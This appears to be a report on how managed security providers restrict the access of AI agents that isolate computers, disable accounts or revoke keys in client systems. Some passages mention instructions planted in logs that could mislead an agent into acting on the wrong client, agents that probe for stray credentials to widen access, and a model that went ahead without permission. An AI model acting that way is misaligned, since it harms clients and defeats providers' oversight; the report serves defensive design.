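# How managed service providers govern AI systems that take containment actions in client environments

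## Providers, clients and containment actions

A managed service provider is a company that runs IT or security for other organisations under contract. A small accountancy firm, for example, cannot pay someone to watch for intruders every night, so it hires a provider that monitors many such firms. Each client normally has its own tenant, a separate area in a shared cloud or security platform with its own users, data and settings. The industry calls the service managed detection and response (MDR) when the contract covers finding intrusions and acting against them.

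Contracts differ in how much the provider does about a threat. Expel, which sells managed detection and response (MDR), publishes a buyers' guide called *Does MDR fix security issues or just detect them?* The guide describes a range from services that send an alert and leave the client to deal with it, to services that deal with it themselves in the client's systems. A containment action is a change meant to stop an intrusion from spreading, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. Analysts and simple scripts have long taken these actions. Some providers now let an agent take them. An agent is an AI system that investigates alerts and can call the tools that change a client's systems.

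### The chain of authority

The client authorizes the provider by contract to act on the client's systems, and the provider delegates that authority to its staff or to an agent. Each delegation can narrow the authority but should never widen it, so an agent should not do anything the client has not allowed the provider to do.

Often the provider sells the service and knows the client, while a second security company's analysts and software do the night work. Sophos, which sells MDR both directly and through providers, describes this arrangement in its service description, *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, where the client is called the provider's "Beneficiary". The provider alone must explain the risks to the client and obtain its consent. The provider is also the contact who approves actions on the client's behalf, including when a Sophos analyst needs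 approval at night. Whether the provider may give that approval depends on its separate contract with the client.

Some actions need no phone call. Sophos advertises that its analysts can act in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office and email service, with "no action required by the customer or MSP". The service description defines a response action as one that Sophos performs "manually or through Sophos's automated systems". A client that agrees to response actions therefore agrees to both methods, and cannot tell from the definition whether a person or a program will isolate its computer.

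### What the actions do

Sophos's published list of response actions covers endpoints (computers and servers), networks, identities and email. Many actions are listed with their reverse, such as isolate and un-isolate, block and unblock, or disable and enable. Others have no reverse action, either because the user can simply sign in again or because the change is permanent. The table shows the main actions and adds a last row for cloud accounts, which the Sophos list doesn't cover.

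| Action | What it changes | What the user notices | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Cuts its network connections, except to the security service | No internet or shared files | One command, if the computer responds |
| Terminate a process | Stops a running program | The program closes, perhaps with unsaved work | Start it again |
| Delete a file | Removes it from the computer | Nothing, or a missing document | Restore from a backup, if one exists |
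| Disable an account | Blocks new sign-ins | Locked out of email and linked services | Enable the account |
| Revoke sessions | Ends existing sign-ins | Has to sign in again | Nothing to undo |
| Reset multi-factor authentication | Removes the registered phone or other second factor | Has to register again | Register again |
| Disable an inbox rule | Stops mail from moving automatically | Little, unless the rule was the user's own | Enable the rule |
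| Claw back an email | Removes a delivered message | The message disappears | No reverse on the list |
| Block an address or domain | Stops traffic to or from it | A site or service stops loading | Unblock it |
| Disable a cloud access key | Stops programs that sign in with the key | Perhaps nothing until a program fails | Reactivate the key or issue a new one |

Isolation is the bluntest of these actions. On a Windows computer that runs Microsoft Defender, a pop-up tells the user that the administrator has disconnected the device and to contact the help desk, as South Dakota State University's *Device Isolation* shows. Mac and Linux users get no such notice, according to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*. In principle, an administrator can release the computer at any time with the same few clicks, but an isolated device behind some web proxies may fail to recover. Microsoft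 supplies a script that forces the release of unresponsive Windows machines. Red Canary, another MDR company, has a support page for cases where release fails, *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*.

If a computer is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, so an isolation ordered at night can take effect when the owner opens the laptop in the morning. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines under Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualisation software, cuts off every virtual machine on it, so an action that appears to affect one computer may stop a whole office.

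Identity actions disrupt the user less but are less certain to work. When someone signs in, the identity service issues tokens, which are data that show each application that the sign-in took place. An intruder who copies a token can often use it without a password or second factor, which is called a stolen session. Revoking sessions is meant to make those tokens useless. *New Action*, an announcement from Guardz, a security platform with its own MDR analysts, describes revocation as a "lighter-touch" alternative to suspending the user, because after revocation the user only has to log back in. Disabling the account goes further but does not always close sessions that are already open. *Response action descriptions*, from the MDR provider Arctic Wolf, says it "may" do so, depending on the integration.

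Revocation also does not always take effect immediately. Microsoft says that an access token from Entra ID, its identity service, lasts an hour by default, and that an application can keep accepting the token until it expires. Many browser applications issue their own session tokens, which Entra ID cannot revoke. Microsoft has closed most of this gap for Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, which end access in near real time when Entra ID notifies them of a revocation. In other applications, an intruder can still be reading files after the provider's log has recorded a successful revocation.

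Email and network actions are mostly easy to reverse. Intruders in a mailbox often create rules that move or hide messages, and Sophos analysts can disable these rules. Blocking a domain or IP address at the firewall is just as simple, but a mistaken block affects everyone behind that firewall, while wrongly disabling an inbox rule affects one person.

A mistaken containment action in a cloud account usually disrupts a program. Programs can use access keys to sign in without a person, and Expel disables leaked keys rather than deleting them so that the client can investigate and replace a key before it is permanently removed. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a script that saves a compromised user's configuration, disables the user's keys, removes the console password and attaches a policy that denies access. A restore mode tries to reverse these changes. AWS warns that containment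 can stop applications that depend on the identity, and that restoration can fail and leave the identity in an inconsistent state. It also strongly advises against reactivating a compromised key, so in practice undoing the action means issuing a new key and updating every program that used the old one.

### Playbooks, recommendations and agents that act

Automatic containment predates AI. *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response*, from the UK's Ministry of Justice, describes a fixed playbook that runs on its cloud platform whenever AWS finds one of the ministry's access keys in a public code repository. Within seconds, the playbook disables the key, attaches a policy that denies the user all access, and pages an engineer. It takes the same steps whether the key belongs to a test account or to a system that thousands of people use, which is acceptable because the trigger is strong evidence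 that the key has been exposed.

When an AI system only makes recommendations, it gathers the evidence and proposes an action, and an analyst decides whether to accept it. Sophos's plans for its platform include agents that "propose actions". Expel also leaves the decision to its analysts: "We automate the remediation action itself, but not the decision to remediate."

When an AI takes containment actions, the software makes the decision as well. Microsoft reports that at QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first detection. Defender took 102 seconds to reach a verdict. It then started an ordinary isolation playbook, which an analyst could have triggered by hand, and finished 26 seconds later. The verdict is the new part of such a system, and governing the system mostly means deciding when to trust that verdict.

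Pondurance, an American MDR company, has gone further than most in its public claims. It announced Kanati, which it calls an autonomous security operations centre, in March 2026, and built it into a service for mid-sized organisations due by the end of April. When Kanati identifies a "high-confidence" compromise of a user's Microsoft 365 session, Pondurance says that it can automatically:

- end all the user's sessions in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace
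- revoke the tokens with which applications renew their access
- make the user enrol again for multi-factor authentication, where policy permits
- restrict or suspend the account "pending analyst review" in elevated-risk cases

The last item most naturally means that the suspension comes first and the analyst reviews it afterwards. How long an innocent employee stays locked out would then depend on how soon an analyst reaches the case, and Pondurance's release does not say how soon that would be. Verdict, a business news site, also lists endpoint isolation among the actions Kanati takes on high-confidence threats, and reports that lower-confidence alerts and more complex incidents go to human analysts. The release does not give the threshold for high confidence, which largely determines which cases Kanati acts on and which go to analysts.

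The company's own descriptions also differ. The release says the service operates "entirely autonomously", while the product page, *Meet Kanati*, says Kanati works "under human analyst oversight". Both can be true if analysts handle what Kanati escalates and review the rest later, but a client would want to know which it is buying. Pondurance claims a 90% improvement in the time from detection to containment but gives no baseline. The product page also uses the 90% figure for the speed of threat analysis, which is a different quantity.

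### What the software permits and what the client has agreed to

Technical permission is what the software lets an identity do, and it can be wider than delegated authority. AWS Security Incident Response, which can contain threats in a customer's cloud accounts, handles the two separately. According to AWS's *Contain*, the customer must create roles that give the service the necessary permissions and must also state a containment preference before the service contains threats proactively. Under the default preference, "Approval Required", the service takes no proactive containment action without explicit authorisation in each case.

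If a company creates the roles in all its accounts and leaves the preference unchanged, the service has the permissions it needs to contain a resource in any of those accounts, but it is authorized to do so only after someone at the company approves that particular case. The roles don't enforce this approval requirement, so the company depends on AWS to follow the preference.

Human analysts routinely have permissions that allow more than the client has authorized, and training, supervision and the prospect of losing their jobs keep most of them within the client's limits. An AI agent with the same permissions won't be constrained by a contract it never receives, so software needs to check the client's limits before the agent's action runs.

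### A stolen session at 02:10

In a hypothetical example, one agent monitors all 200 of a provider's clients, including an accountancy firm, a clinic and a factory. At 02:10 the agent sees a session in use on the accountancy firm's finance account, from a device and a country that the account has never used. An intruder has stolen the session, but the agent cannot be sure of that, because a partner working late abroad on a new laptop would leave much the same trace.

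If the agent waits for someone at the firm to wake up, the intruder has the finance mailbox for the rest of the night, which is long enough to read the invoices, add a rule that hides replies, and email the firm's customers new bank details. If the agent revokes the sessions, the intruder loses access to email almost at once, and a real partner would need about a minute to sign in again. But an intruder who also has the password may come straight back. Disabling the account makes that much harder, but it also locks out the firm's own staff until somebody enables the account again. If the firm uses that account to run its customers' payroll at six in the morning, those customers' employees go unpaid, even though they have no connection to the provider.

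The balance is different at the other clients. Wrongly isolating a computer at the clinic's front desk may hold up patients, and at the factory the isolated computer may be the server that every production system runs on. The provider's size makes this worse. Microsoft claims 99% precision for the verdicts that lead Defender to isolate a device, which, taken at face value, means one in a hundred isolations is wrong. At that rate, an agent that isolated one computer a year at each of the 200 clients would make about two wrong isolations a year. Several errors can also happen at once. If the agent mistakes a popular new remote-access product for an intruder's tool, it can make the same mistake on the same night at every client that has installed it.

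Sophos warns in its service description that changes a client authorises could interrupt or degrade the client's systems, and that refusing to authorise them could let an attack get worse. Before 02:10, the provider has to decide, for each of its 200 clients, what the agent may do on its own, what evidence it needs, and who will fix the mistake if the partner in the hotel turns out to be real.

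## How a client gives a provider access to its systems

The client must grant the provider access separately in each product the provider will work in, because a signed contract does not give access by itself. These grants determine what an agent has technical permission to do.

Providers usually get access in one of four ways. In Microsoft 365, they use granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP), which give them specific administrator roles for a limited period. In Azure, Microsoft's platform for servers and other cloud resources, they use Azure Lighthouse. In AWS, the client creates a role that the provider's account can take on. Many security tools connect through an API, which lets one program send commands to another.

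| Route | Who at the client accepts | What the client's systems then hold | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDAP | Usually a Global Administrator | A policy with the roles and the time span | After 1 to 730 days unless extended, or when either side terminates it |
| Azure Lighthouse | An administrator who deploys the provider's template or accepts its marketplace offer | A delegation of certain Azure resources | When someone removes the delegation |
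| AWS role | An administrator who creates the role | A role with a trust policy and a permission policy | When the client deletes or changes the role |
| API connection | An administrator who consents to the application | An identity for the application, with its permissions | When the client removes the application or its permissions |

### Delegated admin privileges and Nobelium

Before GDAP, resellers of Microsoft's cloud services relied on delegated admin privileges (DAP). A reseller got these privileges when the client accepted an invitation or when the reseller set up the client's tenant. According to Microsoft's *GDAP introduction*, DAP amounted to the Global Administrator role, which controls everything in a tenant. The privileges stayed active until someone removed them.

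A provider could also "preconsent" to one of its own applications, which gave the application the same permissions in every client's tenant without a review. The provider could not audit those consents afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Migrate your CPV/CSP applications to use granular delegated admin privileges*.

Microsoft found that from May 2021 a state-backed group it calls Nobelium targeted managed service providers and cloud resellers to reach their clients. Microsoft also holds Nobelium responsible for the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which reached many organisations through one software supplier. The group took over provider accounts by trying common passwords, sending phishing emails and stealing tokens, not by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's products. It could then use whatever privileges those accounts had in the clients' systems. Often neither the provider nor the client had checked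 those privileges or switched them off when the work ended. In one intrusion Nobelium passed through four providers to reach its target.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *NOBELIUM Attacks on Cloud Services and other Technologies* (25 October 2021) urged administrators to apply Microsoft's mitigations, which included removing unused privileges. Microsoft now cites the attacks as its reason for retiring delegated administration privileges (DAP), and in its *GDAP Migration FAQ for customers* it blames DAP's "longevity and high privileged access".

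### How GDAP works

By December 2023 Microsoft had stopped granting DAP for new customers and made GDAP the default. Setting up a GDAP relationship takes four steps:

1. An administrator at the provider sends a request that lists one or more built-in roles in Entra ID and a duration of 1 to 730 days. The request lapses after 90 days if the client does nothing.
2. Someone at the client reviews the request and accepts it. This is usually a Global Administrator, although Microsoft has added a narrower role that can accept, review and terminate these relationships, according to Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026).
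3. Microsoft writes a cross-tenant access policy into the client's tenant, which records the client's consent to those roles for that period. Two service principals also come into play there. A service principal is an identity that software uses to sign in. These two belong to Microsoft, and they manage the roles and make the access expire.
4. The provider assigns the accepted roles to security groups in its own tenant, as Microsoft's *Grant granular permissions to security groups* sets out. Everyone in those groups can then administer the client's services.

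The client therefore approves the roles but not the people who hold them. Microsoft made this explicit in July 2026, when it rewrote its explanation to say that the provider alone controls who belongs to the groups (the new text is reproduced in Entra Diff's *Cross-tenant delegated administration*, 2026). The provider can keep a separate group for each client, or put every technician into one group that has access to all 200 clients.

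Defender also has its own permission system, so an administrator at the client may have to give the provider's group a Defender role in addition to its GDAP roles. Microsoft advises clients not to grant this role unless they understand why the provider needs it. Because the role is granted after the original request, a client that checks only the roles it first accepted may underestimate what the provider can do.

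A relationship can also last longer than the two-year maximum. A provider can turn on automatic extension without the client's agreement, and the relationship then extends by six months at a time until somebody turns the setting off or ends the relationship. Relationships that include the Global Administrator role cannot extend automatically. A client can end a relationship early in the Microsoft 365 admin portal, and the provider's groups then lose their access.

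How much GDAP narrows access depends on the roles and duration the provider requests. For most types of partner, the default roles for a new customer include Privileged Role Administrator, which can manage role assignments across Entra ID, far more than an agent needs to revoke an ordinary user's sessions. In a guide for customers of AppDirect, a marketplace that resells Microsoft products, Mitchell (2025) explains that Microsoft orders automatically include a GDAP request with a default duration of 730 days. This is the longest term Microsoft allows, and a client that only wanted licences may be asked to approve it.

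### Whether an agent can use GDAP

An agent that runs only as a service principal cannot use an ordinary GDAP relationship. Microsoft does not let a provider give an application Entra roles, either through the relationship or by adding it to a security group. Microsoft also does not support consent for an application acting alone, because such access "isn't compatible with the time-limited minimum-rights contract" behind GDAP.

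Microsoft's workaround pairs the application with a user account. The provider picks or creates a user in its own tenant, adds it to the GDAP group, and has someone sign in once with multi-factor authentication. That sign-in produces a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the application stores and exchanges for access tokens as needed. The refresh token lasts 90 days, but each exchange produces a new one. An agent that works every night can therefore keep going without another human sign-in, so the multi-factor authentication shows only that a person was present at setup.

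The same stored token works for every client that has accepted both the relationship and the application, which saves a provider with 200 clients a great deal of work. Nobelium was looking for this kind of credential, so the provider has to guard the token as carefully as it would guard administrator passwords for all 200 tenants.

A provider can also get access without GDAP, through an application that acts under its own permissions, without a user. An administrator consents to the application, and Microsoft treats this consent as separate from the GDAP relationship. A client that ends the relationship should therefore check whether the application is still in its tenant.

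The client also has less control over how such an application signs in. Companies often use Conditional Access, an Entra feature, to restrict sign-ins by location or device. *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), by the Swiss security firm Compass Security, warns that these policies do not apply to applications that outside companies control. The client cannot, for example, require the provider's application to connect only from the provider's own network addresses.

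Microsoft's newer Tenant Governance service, which uses GDAP's technology, provides a more orderly way to give software access. The provider can include one of its own applications in the request. When the client accepts, Microsoft creates a service principal in the client's tenant with the same permissions, according to Microsoft's *Governance policy templates*. Either side can end the relationship, and the provider must send a new request to change the roles.

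Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance ties the agent's access to a relationship that the client can see and end, but nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that the application's permissions switch off between incidents. The service was still in preview in March 2026, according to Topedia's *New admin roles for Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance* (2026), though Microsoft has since called it "newly available".

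### Azure Lighthouse

Azure Lighthouse covers servers, storage and networks in Azure. It does not cover Microsoft 365 or grant roles in the Entra directory, so it would not help with the accountancy firm's stolen session. It could matter a great deal at the factory if the production servers run in Azure.

The provider lists authorisations in a template it writes or an offer it publishes in Microsoft's marketplace. Each authorisation pairs a user, group or service principal in the provider's tenant with a built-in Azure role. The client can read the list before it delegates a subscription (a billing and management unit in Azure) or a group of resources within one.

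The provider's staff then work from their own tenant and never sign in to the client's. This keeps outside accounts out of the client's directory, but it also means only the provider's Conditional Access policies apply to the staff.

The client can remove the delegation at any time. The provider can remove it only if the authorisations include a specific role for that purpose. The provider's access generally continues if a subscription moves to another company's tenant. When a client sells part of its business, for example, the buyer may inherit a security provider it did not choose.

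Lighthouse does not support custom roles, so a client cannot create one that only lets the provider cut off a virtual machine. It has to grant the closest built-in role instead. Microsoft excludes the Owner role and roles that give direct access to stored data, but some permitted roles expose data indirectly. Microsoft warns that the Virtual Machine Contributor role lets its holder list the access keys of storage accounts, which can open some of the client's data. An agent given that role to stop a compromised server could also obtain keys to files unrelated to the incident.

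#### Permanent and eligible authorisations

An authorisation in Lighthouse can be permanent or "eligible". A permanent authorisation gives standing access, which is always on. An eligible one gives just-in-time access, which means a technician has to activate the role and it expires after a set period. The provider sets the maximum period in advance, between 30 minutes and 8 hours.

The provider can require multi-factor authentication each time a technician activates a role. It can also name up to ten approvers, who may be individuals or groups. Technicians cannot approve their own requests, but all the approvers are in the provider's tenant, so nobody at the client can approve or refuse an activation. If the provider names no approvers, technicians can activate the role at any time without approval.

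Microsoft's *Create eligible authorizations* states that, as of April 2026, an agent running as a service principal could not use eligible authorisations, because service principals had no way to raise their own access. They could not act as approvers either. The technician who investigates one incident a month can therefore have access that expires after half an hour, while the agent that watches all 200 clients has to hold its role permanently. Anyone who takes over the agent's identity could act on many clients at once.

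This limit may no longer apply. Microsoft's comparison of Lighthouse with Tenant Governance, online in July 2026, mentions no change, but it does not discuss service principals and eligible roles. A provider should check Microsoft's current page before designing around the limit.

Microsoft's newer identities for AI agents may well have the same limit. They are still built on the existing service principal infrastructure, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026).

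A provider could have a technician activate the role during each incident, but the agent would then have to wait for that person. The provider might instead run the agent under a user account that needs neither an approver nor a second factor. The access would expire on schedule, but since the agent could renew it at any time, the expiry would protect the client only while the agent was idle. Narrowing what the standing role can do for each task would probably protect the client more.

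### AWS roles and the confused deputy problem

In AWS, a client gives a provider access by creating a role in its own account. The provider supplies its AWS account number, an identifier called an external ID, and a list of the permissions it needs. The client puts the account number and the external ID into the role's trust policy, which determines who may use the role. A separate permission policy determines what the role can do.

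The client then sends the provider the role's full name, its Amazon Resource Name. To act, the provider asks AWS to let it assume the role, and AWS issues temporary credentials. These expire, but the provider can request new ones at any time without asking the client, so in practice an agent has standing access here too.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains the trick that the external ID prevents. Suppose the clinic has created a role for the provider, and the trust policy names only the provider's AWS account. A dishonest client of the same provider learns or guesses the role's name, which is not a secret. It enters that name in the provider's system as if the role were its own, and reports that an intruder has stolen its access keys. The provider assumes the role, gains access to the clinic's account, and disables the clinic's keys. AWS allows this because the request came from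 the provider. The provider is the "confused deputy" because someone without power over the clinic's account has tricked it into misusing its own legitimate power.

An external ID prevents this trick. The provider gives each client a different ID, and the clinic's trust policy accepts only requests that carry the clinic's ID. When the dishonest client submits the clinic's role name, the provider's system attaches the dishonest client's ID to the request, and AWS refuses it. The ID doesn't have to be secret, but it has to be unique to each client, and the provider has to generate it, because a client that could choose its own ID could choose the clinic's.

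AWS (2025) also tells providers to test each new role with and without the correct external ID, and not to store a role that works without it. *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, a survey of 90 vendors by the security company Praetorian, found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% displayed it correctly to the client but did not validate it on their own servers. The survey is undated, so its figures are weak evidence about vendors today.

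Who attaches the ID matters more when the provider uses an AI agent. If the provider's software looks up the ID of the client whose alert opened the case, the agent cannot reach the clinic while it is working for another client. If the agent can choose both the role and the ID, a mix-up between two cases or a misleading instruction planted in a log file could lead it to choose the wrong client's role and the matching ID. AWS would then accept the request because the two match.

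#### Temporary delegation

AWS now offers outside companies access that expires. It introduced this feature, called temporary delegation, for initial deployments, occasional maintenance and upgrades (AWS, 2025). The outside company requests specific permissions for a set duration, someone at the client approves the request, and the access ends automatically after at most 12 hours. The outside company never receives permissions that the approver lacks, according to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*.

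Not every provider can use temporary delegation. AWS requires a partner to belong to its ISV Accelerate programme, which is for software companies, and to list a product in its marketplace with a "Deployed on AWS" badge. A provider that sells only services would have no product to list. The partners at launch included the security companies CrowdStrike, Rapid7 and SentinelOne. *Streamline customer onboarding and accelerate time-to-value with AWS IAM temporary delegation*, by Siauw, Bansal and Botadra, describes these companies as using the feature mostly to set up their products.

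Temporary delegation is also little help to an agent that needs to act at two in the morning, because someone at the client has to approve the request before access begins. For continuing work, a partner can use its temporary access to create an ordinary role that remains after the 12 hours end. The partner must attach a permission boundary, which caps what the role can do, and the client can inspect it before approving. But the partner uses the same boundary for every customer and cannot adjust it for one of them, according to AWS's *Understanding permissions*. The clinic and the factory would get the same boundary, however different their systems are, and would need other controls to restrict the role further.

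### API connections to security tools

Many providers act through a security product that the client already owns. One is Expel, whose analysts decide on each remediation before software carries it out. Its guide *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes the setup for disabling accounts. The client needs an Azure administrator who can grant permissions to applications. The administrator can consent to the permissions that Expel's ready-made integration requests, or the client can create its own application for Expel to use and add the permissions by hand.

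Some of the eight permissions to add match the task closely, such as those for enabling or disabling accounts and for revoking sessions. Others grant much broader access. For example, Directory.ReadWrite.All lets the application read and change much of the client's directory, including records unrelated to a stolen account.

Clients that also keep accounts on a domain controller, an in-house server that handles sign-ins, have to grant Expel more access. If Expel disabled only the cloud copy of an account, the next synchronisation could enable it again. Expel therefore also runs a script on the domain controller through Live Response, Defender's tool for remote commands. The client has to switch on Live Response for servers and allow it to run unsigned scripts.

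Expel promises to use this power only for the remediation actions that the client has opted into. The setting does not enforce this limit, because a script that disables one account needs the same permission as a script that disables all of them. The client therefore trusts Expel's systems to send only the right script.

Expel lets the client set some limits within its platform. The client can list accounts that Expel should always disable or never disable. Once the client has created a list, Expel assigns it a task for any account the list doesn't cover. Expel's remediation for disabling accounts does not work on administrators or other users with privileged roles. If the accountancy firm's finance account had such a role, someone would have to disable it another way.

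A client that creates its own application may be able to restrict the network addresses from which the application signs in, which Expel's integration does not allow. The client would use Conditional Access, which Compass Security notes can cover applications that belong to a single tenant if the client pays for Microsoft's Workload ID Premium licence.

The client can end an API connection by removing the application or withdrawing its permissions, but the consent has no expiry date to prompt a review. If the provider later replaces the analyst who uses the connection with an AI agent that needs the same permissions, Microsoft has no reason to ask the client to consent again. The client will learn of the change only if the provider tells it.

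## Restricting an agent by client and by workflow

Clients usually grant more access than any single task requires. For example, Microsoft's application permission for revoking sessions covers every user in a tenant, although a stolen session normally involves only one. A provider that wants its agent to act only on the right account at the right client has to add its own restrictions. Some apply to a client, and others apply to a workflow, which is a defined sequence of steps for one kind of case, such as a stolen session or a leaked cloud key.

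### The intersection rule

An agent should take an action only if all of the following allow it:

- the client's grant, meaning what the client has agreed the provider may do
- the provider's rules, which say which of those actions an agent may take and which need an analyst
- the workflow's rules, which say what this kind of case calls for
- the facts of the open case, which say whose account, key or computer the evidence concerns

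In set notation, where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common:

permitted actions = client's grant ∩ provider's rules ∩ workflow's rules ∩ facts of the case

Suppose the clinic lets the provider isolate computers, disable accounts and deactivate cloud access keys. The provider reserves disabling accounts for its analysts, so the agent can only isolate computers and deactivate keys. The leaked-key workflow allows only deactivating keys, and the open case concerns one key. The agent may therefore deactivate that key and do nothing else.

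If one set leaves out an action, the agent can't take it, even if the other sets include it. For example, if an engineer mistakenly adds "delete the key" to the workflow, the agent still can't delete the key at the clinic, because the clinic never agreed to deletion. The rule doesn't stop an action that all four sets wrongly allow.

AWS combines several controls in this way. According to its *Policy evaluation logic*, when a company has an organisation-wide policy and a permission boundary, both of them and the identity's own policy must allow an action. An explicit denial overrides any permission, so the clinic can forbid changes to a particular user, and no rule the provider writes can permit them.

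Grants from the same client combine. If a provider holds a GDAP role, a Defender role and an application permission in one tenant, it has technical permission to do everything the three allow together. This can exceed what the client agreed to, so the provider has to keep a separate record of the agreement and treat that record as the client's grant.

### Limits that software does not enforce

The easiest restriction to add is a line in the agent's instructions, such as "act only on the client in this case". This line is worth including because it makes compliance more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it, and misleading text in a log can lead the language model to act against it. If an agent followed the instruction in 999 cases out of 1,000 and handled 50 cases a night, it would violate the instruction about once every 20 nights.

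The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also sceptical of relying on the model alone. Its *Back to the Future* warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may find stray credentials and use them to gain more access. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests in which, among other problems, it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

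A limit on a service can also restrict what analysts do without restricting what they can access. In Microsoft Defender Experts for XDR, Microsoft's analysts investigate and respond to incidents in a customer's systems. A customer can choose "scoped coverage" and list the devices and users it wants covered in two groups. The analysts take response actions only on those devices and users. If an incident also affects a device outside the groups, they tell the customer but take no action on that device. However, Microsoft stated in July 2025 that the analysts "still have access to your entire tenant".

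If the factory puts its office computers in scope and leaves out its production servers, the analysts have agreed not to touch the servers, but the scope setting does not stop them. Changes to the groups also take some time to apply, so a server the factory removes in the evening may still count as in scope that night.

Microsoft restricts these analysts in other ways. The customer chooses their roles, and an analyst must request access and get approval inside Microsoft before receiving a role for a limited time. Analysts must also connect from secured workstations with multi-factor authentication, according to Microsoft. These controls determine who can enter the tenant, when, and with which role, but they don't separate the office computers from the production servers. An AI agent with the same access would need another control to keep it away from the servers.

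### One identity or many

A provider can enforce some of the limits through the identities its agent uses to sign in. Using one identity for every client is easiest when the agent works at a large scale, but a mistake by the agent or theft of its credentials can then affect all of them. As an example of that scale, LimaCharlie's *Agentic SecOps Platform for MSSPs*, a security platform's sales page, quotes a customer who says an AI agent now handles 60 email quarantine tickets a day across 250 client tenants.

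The table compares three designs for a provider with 200 clients. It assumes five workflows and credentials that the provider renews every 90 days.

| Design | Identities | What a stolen credential opens | What happens if the agent names the wrong client | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identity for all clients | 1 | Every workflow at all 200 clients | The action runs at the wrong client | About 4 |
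| One identity per client | 200 | Every workflow at one client | The action fails, unless the software also picks the wrong client's credential | About 800 |
| One identity per client and workflow | 1,000 | One workflow at one client | The same, but a wrong pick allows only one workflow's actions | About 4,000 |

Software can do the renewals, so setup and review probably take more work. If each workflow has its own identity, an administrator at every client may have to approve five sets of permissions instead of one, and the provider must keep 1,000 sets correct as its workflows change.

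An agent can mix up clients even when no attacker is involved. Two clients may each have a computer called SERVER01, or the agent may carry a name over from an earlier case. If the agent uses the same identity for every client, the wrong client's systems receive a valid request from a trusted provider. The security company Tenable describes a similar weakness in AWS, whose logging service uses the same name in every account. If a customer lets that name write to its storage without restricting the source, another customer's logs can be written there too.

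Separate identities also need separate credentials. If the provider keeps all 200 credentials on one server, an intruder on that server gets all of them, and the design protects only against mix-ups and the loss of a single credential.

#### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which was generally available by June 2026, allows many agent identities to depend on one set of credentials. An organisation creates the identities from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the identities have none of their own. Microsoft explains that a provider can publish a blueprint for its clients to add to their tenants. A provider could therefore have an identity in each of 200 tenants that all depend on the same credentials. Microsoft warns that a compromised blueprint can affect every agent identity under it.

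By default, Microsoft advises using one blueprint per trust boundary. A provider with 200 clients that treats each client as a boundary would need 200 blueprints. If that is too many, it could put 20 clients under each of ten blueprints, so that a stolen credential exposes 20 clients instead of all 200.

Permissions can also spread within a blueprint. If a provider marks a service's permissions as inheritable and a client's administrator then grants them to the blueprint, every agent identity made from it in that tenant receives them. The clinic could end up with five workflow identities with the same permissions. To keep the workflows' permissions separate, the provider has to request them for each agent identity individually.

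Microsoft limits other companies' management platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint when the platforms act without a user. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, describes the limit as applying per tenant. Five identities in each client's tenant would be well under the limit, but a provider that kept all 1,000 in its own tenant would need at least four blueprints.

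This work lets the provider stop part of the service. Microsoft recommends a unique identity for each agent so that an administrator can disable one without affecting the others. If the leaked-key agent misbehaves at the clinic, the provider can disable its identity and leave the stolen-session agent running.

### Short-lived credentials

A fixed API key works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it, and NIST points out that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. A short-lived credential expires by itself, which limits how long a thief can use it. The provider can also issue a separate credential for each task, with only the permissions that task needs.

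#### Token exchange

OAuth is a standard for giving software limited access to a service by means of tokens. In a token exchange, software presents one token and receives another for a narrower purpose. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* sets out an exchange for agents that act without a user:

1. The software that runs the agent presents the blueprint's credential to Entra ID and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra ID returns an intermediate token.
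2. The software presents the intermediate token as that agent identity and names the service it wants to call. Entra ID returns an access token for that service.

Microsoft says that Foundry, its platform for building agents, runs the exchange automatically whenever an agent calls a tool. The blueprint's credential can stay in the surrounding software and never enter the language model's input.

The exchange restricts the token to one agent identity and one service, but not to one case. The request specifies the "default" scope, which includes every permission the identity already has for that service. If the identity can revoke any user's sessions, anyone with the token can do the same until it expires.

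Newer standards are meant to close this gap. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which let software request access in much finer detail than a traditional scope allows, and Transaction Tokens, which are designed to narrow authority as one program passes it to the next. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret held by its rightful user, so a copied token doesn't work without that secret. A provider can use these standards only where the client's systems accept them.

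#### AWS session policies

AWS can already restrict a credential to one case. When the provider's software assumes a client's role, it can include a session policy, which lists permissions for that session. The session receives only the permissions that appear in both the role's policy and the session policy, so a session policy can never add to the role's permissions, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. In AWS's example, a role can list, read, write and delete files in one storage area, but the session cannot delete them because the session policy leaves out deletion.

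This gives a provider much of the benefit of 1,000 identities while it maintains only 200 roles, one per client, and five policy templates. Its software fills in the details for each case. AWS limits the policy text to 2,048 characters, which is plenty for a single key but too short for a long list of resources.

Session policies are optional, however, and if the software requesting credentials doesn't send one, the session gets everything the role allows. A session policy can restrict a misled agent that receives only the narrowed credentials, but not an intruder who takes over the requesting software, because the intruder can leave the policy out. For its most disruptive workflows, a provider may still want a separate role in each client's account, with a trust policy that accepts only the identity for that workflow.

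### A leaked cloud key at the clinic

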